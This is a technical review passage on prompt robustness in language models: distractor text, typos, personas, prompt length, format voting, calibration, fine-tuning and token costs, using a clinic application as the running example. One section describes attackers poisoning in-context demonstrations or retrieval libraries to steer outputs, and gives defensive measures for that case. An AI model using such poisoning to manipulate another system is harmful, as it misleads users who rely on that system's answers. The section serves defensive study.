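Letting the model reason before it answers reduces the effect of irrelevant text. GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning mode, so Zhang and colleagues told it to think step by step. The arrows in the table show the change from adding this instruction, in points.

| Benchmark | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 → 1.3 | 19.7 → 6.4 |
| GPQA | 5.6 → 2.3 | 22.7 → 3.7 |
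| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 → 0.8 | 5.4 → 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 → 1.7 | 11.8 → 7.6 |

The improvement was large on the two benchmarks where careful reasoning helps and smaller on SimpleQA, perhaps because thinking longer can't supply a fact the model has failed to recall. The results on Humanity's Last Exam mean little, because GPT-4.1 gets so few of those questions right.

GPT-5.4 improved similarly on MMLU-Pro when its reasoning setting went from none to low, which brought it close to the steadier GPT-5.5. Higher settings did not consistently help further, and worst-tail degradation did not fall from the medium setting to the high one for either model. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

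Reasoning gives less protection against typos than against a cluttered prompt. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, missing function words and extra spaces. Step-by-step reasoning made the model more accurate but reduced the average drop from these changes only from 2.79 points to 2.38. Turning on reasoning to offset the harm from a cluttered prompt may therefore do little about errors in users' questions.

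The more direct fix is to leave out the irrelevant text. If the clinic's questions are about blood pressure, the program can send the latest reading and the current drugs instead of the whole record. The developer can then rerun the trial to see whether the flips caused by the longer prompt have stopped.

### Text that looks relevant

A passage can share the question's vocabulary and still lead to the wrong answer. Suppose the clinic's program adds a family history that mentions the mother's hypotension. A model might then read the misspelling "hyptension" as "hypotension", even though the family history describes someone else. Random text would not suggest that reading.

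In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of text on 11 datasets, which covered questions with retrieved documents, reasoning, use of software tools, and tests of a model's biases and attitudes. They tested each question alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a distractor that a language model had written to resemble the question. They removed examples in which the extra text could help, which left 2,766 for each setting.

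In all seven models, the look-alike text lowered the overall score more than either kind of unrelated text did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell by 9.0 percent with random documents, 19.6 percent with chat histories and 38.3 percent with look-alike text. These are relative falls, so the look-alike text lowered the score from 77.8 to 48.0.

The headline figure of about 80 percent needs more caution because it comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends on how Lee and colleagues combined scores across datasets. They used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can reduce sharply. The small model's score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which lowered its overall score from 32.4 to 6.3. With an ordinary average of the same 11 results, the losses are smaller but still serious. The small model's score falls by 45 percent, from about 48 to 27,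 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's falls by 29 percent instead of 38.

The drop in scores also varied greatly between tasks. With look-alike text, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one set of questions that require several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. On BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on social stereotypes, it fell from 94.0 to 60.5. Lee and colleagues attribute the BBQ drop to random text, but their results table lists the 60.5 under look-alike text and a score of 90.0 under a random document.

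Giving the models tools made them more vulnerable to clutter. A system that could call a retriever and a calculator beat the plain model on clean inputs but did worse on all three kinds of cluttered input. The researchers suggest that such systems rely on whatever their tools return and carry early mistakes into later steps.

More reasoning didn't seem to help here. When Lee and colleagues sorted the added texts by their similarity to the question, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning as similarity rose. The models may have spent the extra reasoning examining text that looked useful. Reasoning did help in the experiment with invented words, but the two results may not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues changed the reasoning setting, while Lee and colleagues observed how much each model wrote. Confusion could have caused the longer reasoning, rather than the other way around.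 Reasoning may also help a model set aside gibberish but give it more chances to build on a believable falsehood.

To detect this failure, a developer can test the model with the real passages and with unrelated passages of the same length. If only the real passages lower accuracy on some questions, their content is misleading the model. The wrong answers are another clue, because they often repeat a name, number or condition from the passage. In the family-history example, the developer would find the word "hypotension" in the added text.

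The fix is to choose the text more carefully. The clinic's program can label each item with the person and date it concerns, or leave out the family history. Sending fewer passages may also help. As Lee and colleagues increased the number of look-alike texts from zero to ten, the models became steadily less certain of their output, though less certain output is not necessarily less accurate.

### Telling the model to ignore distractions

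A developer might prefer to keep all the text and instruct the model to use only what matters. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such an instruction in *Breaking Focus*, later retitled *Adaptive Distraction*. They expanded multiple-choice questions with material that fitted the subject but was not needed for the answer. An automated search kept the additions that made models fail, provided checks showed that the question had kept its meaning and had not grown too long.

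Adding text found by searching for wording that causes errors lowered accuracy sharply. On MMLU, GPT-4o fell from 87.0 to 55.2 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 87.7 to 64.5 percent. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4o-mini fell from 85.7 to 22.0 percent. These models date from 2024, and the results don't predict the effect of an ordinary irrelevant paragraph, because the text was selected to cause errors. In a comparison on a smaller sample, text written without a search lowered average accuracy from 84.3 to 77.4 percent, while the searched text lowered it to 32.3 percent.

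The instruction to focus on the essential parts of the question barely changed accuracy on the altered questions, with differences between −1.3 and +2.6 points across seven models. GPT-4o went from 39.0 to 39.1 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 49.5 to 48.1. The models could evidently answer many of the questions, because they had done so before the additions. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models are weak at separating essential from inessential text, an ability that an instruction doesn't supply.

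Lee and colleagues obtained similar results with a prompt designed to help models find and use information in a large body of text. The prompt changed two Qwen models' overall scores by −6.2 to +2.0 percent, depending on the kind of clutter. The small DeepSeek model improved with look-alike text but got worse with chat histories. Three methods that used a language model to refine the prompt or organize the context were more elaborate but didn't noticeably help either. They removed only some of the clutter and sometimes discarded information the task required.

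Both studies found that training worked better. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on pairs of right and wrong answers to altered questions, which raised accuracy on such questions by 17.5 to 48.5 points. Lee and colleagues found that training on worked answers usually made their models worse, while reinforcement learning, which rewards good output, usually made them better. They got the best results by also rewarding the model for quoting the useful part of the text, which raised Qwen3-4B's overall score with look-alike text from 24.6 to 33.4.

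These findings match the weak results for warnings about typos. A developer can still test a sentence such as "Ignore anything that does not concern this patient", since it takes only a minute to write. But if the test shows that a passage misleads the model, removing the passage is much more likely to work than adding an instruction to ignore it.

### Personas and encouragement

Developers often open a prompt with a role for the model ("You are an experienced doctor") or a remark about the answer's importance. Romanou and colleagues treated such phrases as perturbations. They tested a persona, an emotional appeal and an explanatory paraphrase, which adds a reworded explanation to the question. The table shows how many points each addition lowered accuracy in prompts without demonstrations, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

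| Model | Persona | Emotional appeal | Explanatory paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 4.01 | 4.07 | 4.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.31 | 2.11 | none; rose by 2.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.78 | 2.53 | none; rose by 1.81 |

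The paper's summary reports only the worst of the three additions for each model, with losses ranging from 0.79 points for Qwen3-4B to 14.78 for Llama 3.1 8B. The separate results are more useful to a developer. Llama 3.1 8B did much worse with the persona, a little worse with the emotional appeal and slightly better with the paraphrase. None of the additions raised the accuracy of the two commercial models or the three Qwen models in this setting.

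Some of Llama 3.1 8B's loss of accuracy may come from the format of its answers. When the prompt also contained demonstrations, adding the persona cut accuracy from 33.13 to 16.16 percent. Most of the questions have four or five options, so guessing would usually score above 20 percent. The lower score suggests that the scoring program couldn't read many of the answers, perhaps because the persona changed the model's writing style. Counting the unreadable answers would show whether this happened.

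GPT-5's losses are also hard to attribute to the phrases themselves. It lost about as much when the researchers put spaces around punctuation (3.68 points) as when they added a persona. They ran each prompt only once, so the results can't show whether GPT-5 is sensitive to these phrases in particular or to almost any change inside the text.

An added phrase can also interact with a user's mistakes. Romanou and colleagues made pairs of changes to MMLU prompts for Qwen3-8B and found that two changes together usually did more harm than one, with losses of up to about 45 points. The order of the changes also affected the result. A persona that looks harmless on clean questions should therefore be tested on misspelled ones too.

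Because the phrases are short, a developer can easily test for this failure by removing one phrase at a time, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and comparing the answers. If a phrase doesn't raise accuracy on perturbed questions, there is no reason to keep it for robustness, though it may still serve another purpose, such as setting the tone of a letter to a patient.

### The effect of length alone

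Long additions usually contain more irrelevant and misleading material than short ones, so worse results with a long prompt don't prove that length is the cause. To test the effect of length, an experiment has to vary the length while keeping the kind of content the same.

Zhang and colleagues did this with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens of invented words. Even ten tokens caused noticeable instability on MMLU-Pro, and longer texts generally caused more. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's stopped growing after 100. So cutting an irrelevant text from 10,000 tokens to 1,000 would probably help GPT-5.4 but make little difference to GPT-5.5.

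The length of the added context also affected which questions changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. For GPT-5.5, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.24. Testing with a short sample of the context therefore can't reliably show which questions will fail with the full version.

Earlier studies found losses in average accuracy as well. Zhang and colleagues cite Levy and colleagues (2024) and Du and colleagues (2025), who showed that irrelevant filler and even blank space can lower performance. They also cite a 2026 study by Rodionov and colleagues, in which long irrelevant text shortened the models' reasoning and made their answers worse. Zhang and colleagues' own data partly match that result. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 2,040 tokens of reasoning per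 MMLU-Pro question without the invented words and 1,630 with them, although its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. GPT-5.4 at its high setting wrote slightly more with them, so reasoning doesn't get shorter in every model.

Extra length sometimes helps. The same review mentions a study in which a carefully chosen number of repeated meaningless tokens improved performance, and blank insertions helped some of the models in the experiments on explanations described earlier. These gains depend on the model and the amount of text, so they are a poor basis for a prompt that has to keep working after a model upgrade.

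Making the question itself longer can also lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested longer rewordings of each question that kept its core meaning. Average accuracy over seven models fell from 84.3 to 75.7 percent. GPT-4o lost 12.2 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.0. The cause is harder to isolate here than in the comparison with invented words, because a longer rewording also changes the vocabulary and may introduce ambiguities.

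Lee and colleagues argue that a distractor's similarity matters more than its length. In their data, more similar distractors led to longer output, but longer ones didn't. This supports their view that the models were examining text that seemed useful, but output length is only an indirect sign of harm.

A developer can separate the effect of added context's length from the effect of its content by testing unrelated text of the same length. Suppose a 3,000-token guideline lowers accuracy on clean questions by four points. If 3,000 tokens of unrelated text lower it by the same amount, length or clutter is the likely cause, and sending only the relevant paragraph should help. If the unrelated text doesn't lower accuracy, the developer should look for something misleading in the guideline. In either case, the developer has to repeat the trial with the shorter version, because cutting the text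 may remove the fact that made it useful.

### When outsiders can change the context

All the failures described so far can happen by accident, but outsiders who can write into the demonstrations or passages can also cause errors on purpose. Context added to protect against misspelled queries then gives an attacker a second target. In the tests of retrieved examples described earlier, swapping the answers in the demonstrations did great damage.

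Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied how few examples an attacker needs to alter to make a small network output a particular wrong number. The networks were trained to infer a numerical rule from examples in the context and apply it to a new case. In the main experiments, the context held 40 examples.

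The researchers proved that in the simplest network, which had a single layer, one altered example is enough to produce any output the attacker wants, because the network cannot detect and discard outliers. In larger networks built like GPT-2, altering the input of one example was also very effective, but attacks that altered only the answers usually had to change several examples. Adding layers did not consistently help.

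A longer context made networks harder to mislead only when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples. When the attacker could alter a fixed proportion, the networks were about equally vulnerable at every length. Three altered examples, for instance, make up 7.5 percent of a context with 40 examples but only 1.5 percent of one with 200. If the attacker instead controls 7.5 percent of the library of examples and the software samples it evenly, a prompt with 200 examples would contain about 15 altered ones.

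The clinic's developer can therefore gain something from more examples if outsiders can change only a few entries. The gain would disappear if patients could submit unlimited messages through a website and the program added them all to the library. Software that retrieves the examples most similar to the query increases the risk, because an attacker can write entries that resemble the questions they want to influence. Altered entries may then make up a much larger share of the prompt than of the library.

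These networks learned only a simple kind of arithmetic, so the numbers don't apply to language models. Anwar and colleagues also trained each network at the context length they tested, so adding examples to an existing model's prompt may work differently. But the general danger also exists for language models. In a 2023 study cited in the paper, Qiang and colleagues made language models produce unwanted outputs by altering the demonstrations.

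Here too, training on contexts with altered examples made networks more resistant to attacks, and training with three altered examples could also protect against attacks that altered seven. Attacks on one large network often failed to produce the intended output in another trained the same way from a different random start. A test on one model is therefore weak evidence of how easily an attacker could steer another.

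Ordinary testing won't reveal this weakness, because the developer's copy of the library is clean. The developer can add a few examples with deliberately wrong answers to a test copy, then count how many prompts include them and how many answers change. If a few of these entries can affect many queries, the library needs stricter control.

A fixed set of demonstrations that only the developer can edit avoids most of the risk. If the software must retrieve material, a person or a separate check should approve new entries before they reach users, and the software should record each entry's source. The clinic could keep patients' messages out of the example library and take blood pressure readings only from entries made by staff. It should also keep old versions of the library so the developer can restore a clean one and identify which answers relied on the altered entries.

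## What it costs and how it compares with other remedies

Added context makes every prompt longer, so the developer pays for the extra text each time a user asks a question. Other remedies need extra calls to the model, access to its probabilities, or a round of training. Each published comparison covers only some of these remedies, but it is easy to work out what each one requires.

### The token bill

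Suppose the clinic's question takes 100 tokens and the developer adds eight demonstrations of 120 tokens each. The prompt grows to 1,060 tokens. At $2 per million input tokens, a million queries cost $2,120 instead of $200.

OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol, one of its flagship models, at that price, with output at $10 per million tokens. Anthropic charges the same for Claude Sonnet 5. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the number of demonstrations does. The same eight demonstrations would add $9,600 per million queries on GPT-6 Astra and $96 on GPT-6 Luna.

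On GPT-6 Sol, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so the 960 extra input tokens cost as much as 192 output tokens. Demonstrations can therefore save at least as much as they cost if they lead the model to answer in one word instead of several paragraphs.

### What caching saves

Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. They store the work done on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. Cached input on GPT-6 Sol costs $0.20 per million tokens. If nearly every request reuses the stored work, the eight demonstrations add about $192 per million queries.

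Storing the block costs more than sending it as ordinary input, so caching saves money only if later requests arrive before the cache expires. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the price for an hour. For most of its models, reusing the text costs a tenth of the input price. The five-minute cache saves money after one reuse and the one-hour cache after two. If the clinic sent one question every ten minutes, the five-minute cache would expire before each new question, and the clinic would pay 25 percent more for the demonstrations than without caching.

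Short blocks may not qualify for caching. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a software vendor's guide, lists a minimum of 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5, 1,024 for Opus 4.8 and 4,096 for Opus 4.6. Of these models, only Opus 5 would cache the clinic's 960 tokens. Where the minimum is 1,024 tokens, a ninth demonstration could lower the bill by making the block long enough to cache. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, nine cached demonstrations would add about $216 per million queries, while eight uncached ones would add $1,920.

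Caching mostly can't help with passages retrieved for each query, because each new passage differs from the text in earlier prompts. If the passage opens the prompt, the demonstrations after it don't match the cache either, so the fixed instructions and demonstrations should come first, followed by the retrieved text and the question. Caching can still help with a patient's record if a doctor asks several questions about the same patient within a few minutes.

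Text that no later request reuses may cost extra. A user of OpenAI's forum warns in *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing* that GPT-5.6 inputs of more than about 1,000 tokens incur the higher price for storing text. If GPT-6 Sol works the same way, a million prompts of 1,060 tokens that never reuse stored text would cost $2,650 instead of $2,120. Developers can check their first bill for this charge.

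For work that can wait, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* halves the price of Claude Opus 5, and the discount also applies to cached text.

### Delay, upkeep and room in the prompt

A model has to process added context before it starts to answer, but it reads much faster than it writes. If it reads 10,000 tokens per second and writes 100, the eight demonstrations add about a tenth of a second, while rewriting a 100-token question adds one second.

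The next table uses these invented speeds and GPT-6 Sol's prices. It assumes a 100-token question, a five-token answer, and a 25-token instruction for the correction step.

| Remedy | Extra calls | Access needed | Extra cost per million queries | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight demonstrations, uncached | 0 | prompt only | $1,920 | 0.1 seconds |
| Eight demonstrations, cached | 0 | prompt only | about $192 | under 0.1 seconds |
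| Correcting the question first | 1 | prompt only | $1,250 | about 1 second |
| Voting over five prompt formats | 4 | prompt only | $1,000 | little, if the calls run at once |
| Calibrating probabilities | 0 | answer probabilities | almost nothing | almost none |
| 300 tokens of reasoning | 0 | prompt only | $3,000 | 3 seconds |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | weights or a vendor's service | mostly a one-time cost | none |

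Which remedy is cheaper depends on the length of the question. Correcting a 1,000-token message means generating about 1,000 tokens, which costs around $10,000 per million messages and takes ten seconds per message. Adding demonstrations costs the same however long the question is.

Someone also has to revise the demonstrations when the accepted answers change and repeat the trial after a model upgrade. The 40,000-call trial described earlier would use about 23 million input tokens at these lengths, which would cost about $46. Staff time will probably cost more. A retrieval system also needs an up-to-date collection of documents and checks on new entries.

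Added text takes up room in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once. Eight short demonstrations use little of a large window, but several retrieved documents could displace part of a long record. Long prompts can also cost more per token. For long-context requests, OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Sol's input price to $4 and raises its output price to $15.

### Correcting the input first

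The simplest corrections don't require a model. A few lines of ordinary code can remove repeated spaces and stray line breaks before the question reaches the prompt. This step takes very little computation and could prevent Claude Opus 4.5's largest word-level loss in Brittlebench. The code should leave spacing alone where it carries meaning, as in programs and tables.

Choosing a remedy for typos takes more judgment. Tests by Mu and colleagues favored correcting them in a separate call, at least for older models. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared correction with several alternatives. They altered the developer's instruction rather than the user's text, and searched for the changes that reduced accuracy most.

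Their main method, self-denoising, gives the model the damaged instruction with a few examples of corrections and asks for a clean version. An iterative version repeats this up to five times, or until the text stops changing. They also fine-tuned a model to make these corrections, using 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts.

One alternative is ensembling, in which the model writes several versions of the instruction, answers with each and takes a majority vote. Another, representation alignment, trains small added layers so that the damaged instruction produces hidden states similar to those of the clean one. A third, perplexity smoothing, replaces words to make the instruction more predictable to a language model.

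The researchers tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks, using six instructions for each. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy, averaged over models, tasks and instructions.

| Method | Drop from character errors (%) | Drop from word replacements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0 | 18.2 |
| Ensembling | 3.7 | 13.0 |
| Representation alignment | 5.3 | 11.3 |
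| Self-denoising, once | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Self-denoising, repeated | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and repeated | 3.0 | 7.2 |

A single round of self-denoising removed about four-fifths of the performance drop from character errors but only a quarter of the drop from word replacements. Word replacements are probably harder to undo because they can leave no misspelling for the model to correct, as when "Evaluate the sentiment" became "Estimating the emotion". Further rounds added little, so a developer can start with one.

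Fine-tuning helped when words were replaced, but the result may be too favorable because some of the training pairs came from PromptBench, the same library that supplied the test instructions.

A developer can proofread a fixed instruction once by hand, so these results matter mainly as evidence that models can correct damaged text. They don't show how well the two models would correct a user's question, where more of the meaning depends on names and numbers. In the QE-RAG tests, searches got worse when small models did the correcting.

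### Voting over several formats

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broadest comparisons of remedies for sensitivity to changes in format. They varied capital letters, spacing, punctuation and the numbering of answer options in 52 multiple-choice and classification tasks from Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks. The tasks covered mathematics, logic, reading comprehension and the detection of harassment and stereotypes.

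They tested eight open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The baseline prompt contained two demonstrations in the same format as the question. They compared it with five remedies:

- **Template ensembles** average the answer probabilities over five prompt formats.
- **Batch calibration** corrects for a model's general preference for some answers.
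- **Sensitivity-aware decoding** replaces random tokens in the input and penalizes answers whose probabilities change a lot.
- **LoRA with varied formats** fine-tunes the model on examples in many formats. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.
- **LoRA with a consistency loss** also penalizes the model for giving different output in different formats.

For each task, Seleznyov and colleagues measured the spread, which is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy over ten formats. Template ensembles significantly reduced the average spread in four of the eight models but lowered accuracy. The researchers traced the lower accuracy to individual formats that worked badly and pulled down the average. Sensitivity-aware decoding ranked last in overall performance, despite needing several runs per question.

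Large models were much steadier. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was only 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Commercial interfaces don't always provide probabilities, so for the two large models the researchers took a majority vote over the answers instead of averaging probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy without vote (%) | Accuracy with vote (%) | Spread without vote (points) | Spread with vote (points) |
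|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task without lowering average accuracy. On individual tasks the spread without voting still reached 8 to 10 points, so voting may be worthwhile where a wrong answer would do serious harm. But a developer normally controls the prompt's format and can test several, then keep a good one without paying for more calls.

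Voting over formats can't be expected to fix typos, because all five prompts would contain the same "hyptension" and the model could misread it the same way each time. Seleznyov and colleagues didn't test typos.

Another way to average, for multiple-choice questions, is to rotate the order of the options and average each option's probability over the rotations. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) tested this with six open models on tasks with 20 options. The share of flipped answers fell in every model. In Qwen3-8B, for example, it fell from 23.0 to 7.7 percent, and accuracy rose from 74.7 to 80.0 percent. But each rotation needs another call, and the method helps only when the order of the options affects the answer.

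### Calibrating the probabilities

Batch calibration needs no extra calls if the model's interface gives the probability of each possible answer. For a question x and a batch of B questions, it chooses the answer y with the highest value of:

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log p(y\mid x_i)$$

The second term measures how strongly the model favors that answer in general. Suppose the clinic's model gives "Raise" a probability of 60 percent and "Lower" 40 percent, with log-probabilities of −0.51 and −0.92. If the averages over the batch are −0.36 for "Raise" and −1.20 for "Lower", subtracting them gives corrected scores of −0.15 and 0.28, which changes the answer to "Lower".

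In tests by Seleznyov and colleagues, batch calibration raised average accuracy in all eight open models and significantly reduced the spread in six, the best result for steadiness in the main comparison.

Calibration has a serious weakness when one answer is much more common than the others. If nearly all the clinic's questions call for "Raise", the model should favor that answer, but calibration works against that preference. To test this, the researchers changed each task so that 90 percent of the examples had the same correct answer. They ranked calibration, ensembles, sensitivity-aware decoding, LoRA and the baseline by a measure that accounts for unequal classes. Calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, while the baseline's improved from 2.9 to 2.7. LoRA stayed first at 1.7, though its score also fell.

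*AnyJev Technical Report* found that correcting for a general preference after averaging over rotations had little further benefit, changing accuracy by −0.3 to +1.6 points. The two methods may partly correct the same bias.

Taking the answer option the model rates most probable can give steadier results than letting the model write an answer. With Gemma 2 9B, Seleznyov and colleagues measured a standard deviation across prompt formats of about 16 points for written answers and 1.5 for the most probable option. They accepted written answers only if they exactly matched the expected text, so part of the difference may come from scoring. Hua and colleagues found the opposite with a Gemma 2 model, whose accuracy varied greatly when they compared option probabilities. A developer should therefore test both methods with the application's own prompts.

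This advice doesn't extend to long answers. In a poster, Seleznyov and colleagues report that the token selection method least sensitive to format on GSM8K depended on the model, and that one method could be twice as sensitive as another.

### Reasoning before answering

In the test of Claude Opus 4.5 described earlier, step-by-step reasoning did little to offset errors in the question. Romanou and colleagues also report the underlying accuracies on six benchmarks.

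| Prompt | Clean accuracy (%) | Perturbed accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 |
| With reasoning | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.43 points on perturbed questions and 1.02 points on clean ones, so the accuracy drop from perturbation shrank by only 0.41 points. With almost 250,000 answers, this difference is statistically significant, but it has little practical value for most applications.

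The clean score without reasoning is far above the 78.64 percent in Brittlebench's main results. Part of the gap may be because the reasoning analysis left out questions where the program couldn't extract an answer. The analysis therefore mostly measures how well the model solved the questions, and may miss failures caused by the answer format.

Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when errors in the question don't damage the reasoning. GPT-5 rated the quality of Claude's written reasoning from 0 to 100, and perturbations lowered the rating by about two points. Reasoning tended to be rated higher when the answer was correct. But GPT-5 saw the correct answer while it graded, so it may have favored reasoning that reached that answer.

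At GPT-6 Sol's prices, 300 tokens of reasoning cost more than eight uncached demonstrations. The reasoning may be worth the money on hard problems, but not just to handle typos.

### Fine-tuning as the benchmark to beat

If the developer can train the model, fine-tuning is an alternative to adding context. Seleznyov and colleagues found that LoRA with varied formats gave much higher accuracy than the methods that didn't change any weights. But it significantly reduced the spread in only one of the eight models and increased it in another. Adding a consistency loss made both accuracy and spread worse than using varied formats alone.

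The gain in accuracy also depended on the training data. New combinations of familiar format elements hardly affected the fine-tuned models. But when the researchers trained on about 50,000 examples from a different dataset, accuracy was lower than with the two-demonstration prompt. A developer with few examples from the actual task may therefore get better results by putting some of them in the prompt.

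Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared fine-tuning to adding four demonstrations to the prompt, under larger changes of wording. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the reference answer.

Fine-tuning on one wording per dataset beat demonstrations in three models. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average score was 0.192 with demonstrations and 0.479 with fine-tuning. The exception was Qwen3-8B, the strongest model before training, which scored 0.660 with demonstrations and 0.634 after fine-tuning on one wording. Fine-tuning it on several wordings raised the score to as much as 0.673 and was also slightly better on the worst wording, at 0.477 to 0.485 against 0.469.

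These models had not previously been trained to follow instructions, which put demonstrations at a disadvantage. A commercial model probably behaves more like Qwen3-8B, so demonstrations could work almost as well as fine-tuning without a training run.

Arranging the training data well matters more than using an elaborate method. In small models, Sadrieh and Štefánik got the most reliable results on the worst wording by using a single wording in each batch, the group of examples behind one update of the weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the score on the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363. When they mixed all the wordings of an example in one batch, the updates conflicted on 57 to 64 percent of the weights. Two methods that explicitly reward consistency rarely did better than single-wording batches.

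*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) also reports that training on more wordings made models steadier, though the benefit leveled off. Choosing the wordings carefully couldn't make up for having too few.

Fine-tuning still left a large gap between the best and worst wording, 40 to 57 percent of performance in the study by Sadrieh and Štefánik. Neither they nor Seleznyov and colleagues trained on misspelled questions, so their results don't show how well fine-tuning would protect against typos.

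Whether fine-tuning or adding demonstrations is cheaper depends on the number of queries. Suppose fine-tuning costs $5,000, including the work of preparing examples, and the trained model costs the same to run as the original. Adding eight demonstrations to each prompt on GPT-6 Sol would cost that much after about 2.6 million queries, or about 26 million if the demonstrations are cached. A model upgrade before then would favor demonstrations.

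### Which remedy to try first

The table is for developers who have already used code to remove stray spaces and line breaks. The evidence often comes from small or older models, so each choice needs to be tested on the model in use.

| Type of perturbation | Access to the model | Who can write into the context | Budget | Try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo with two possible meanings | prompt only | staff | low | Fetch the missing fact by record number | Indirect: correct passages offset most typo losses in the tests by Perçin and colleagues |
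| Typo with one likely meaning | prompt only | developer | one extra call | Correct the question separately, leaving names and numbers alone | Moderate for older models: Mu and colleagues; Agrawal and colleagues on instructions |
| Typo with one likely meaning | prompt only | developer | no extra calls | One to three fixed, clean demonstrations | Mixed: often more right answers, but a similar drop |
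| Typo in a search query | search model can be trained | reviewed sources | training | Train the search system on damaged queries | Moderate: the drop fell from 3.8 to 2.2 points in QE-RAG |
| Format change, fixed set of answers in similar proportions | answer probabilities | developer | very low | Batch calibration | Good for small models: Seleznyov and colleagues |
| Format change that the developer can't prevent | prompt only | developer | several extra calls | Majority vote over formats | Moderate: two large models on ten tasks |
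| Reworded instructions, many queries | weights | developer | training | Fine-tune on many wordings | Good for small models, but a large gap remains: Sadrieh and Štefánik |
| Irrelevant text in the prompt | prompt only | staff | low | Remove the text, then test reasoning | Good for reasoning on GPT-4.1; removal follows from the cause |
| Wording chosen by an attacker | weights | outsiders can add examples | training | Adversarial training, with outsiders' entries kept out of the prompt | Limited: accuracy under attack stayed near 30 percent in the tests by Yu and colleagues |
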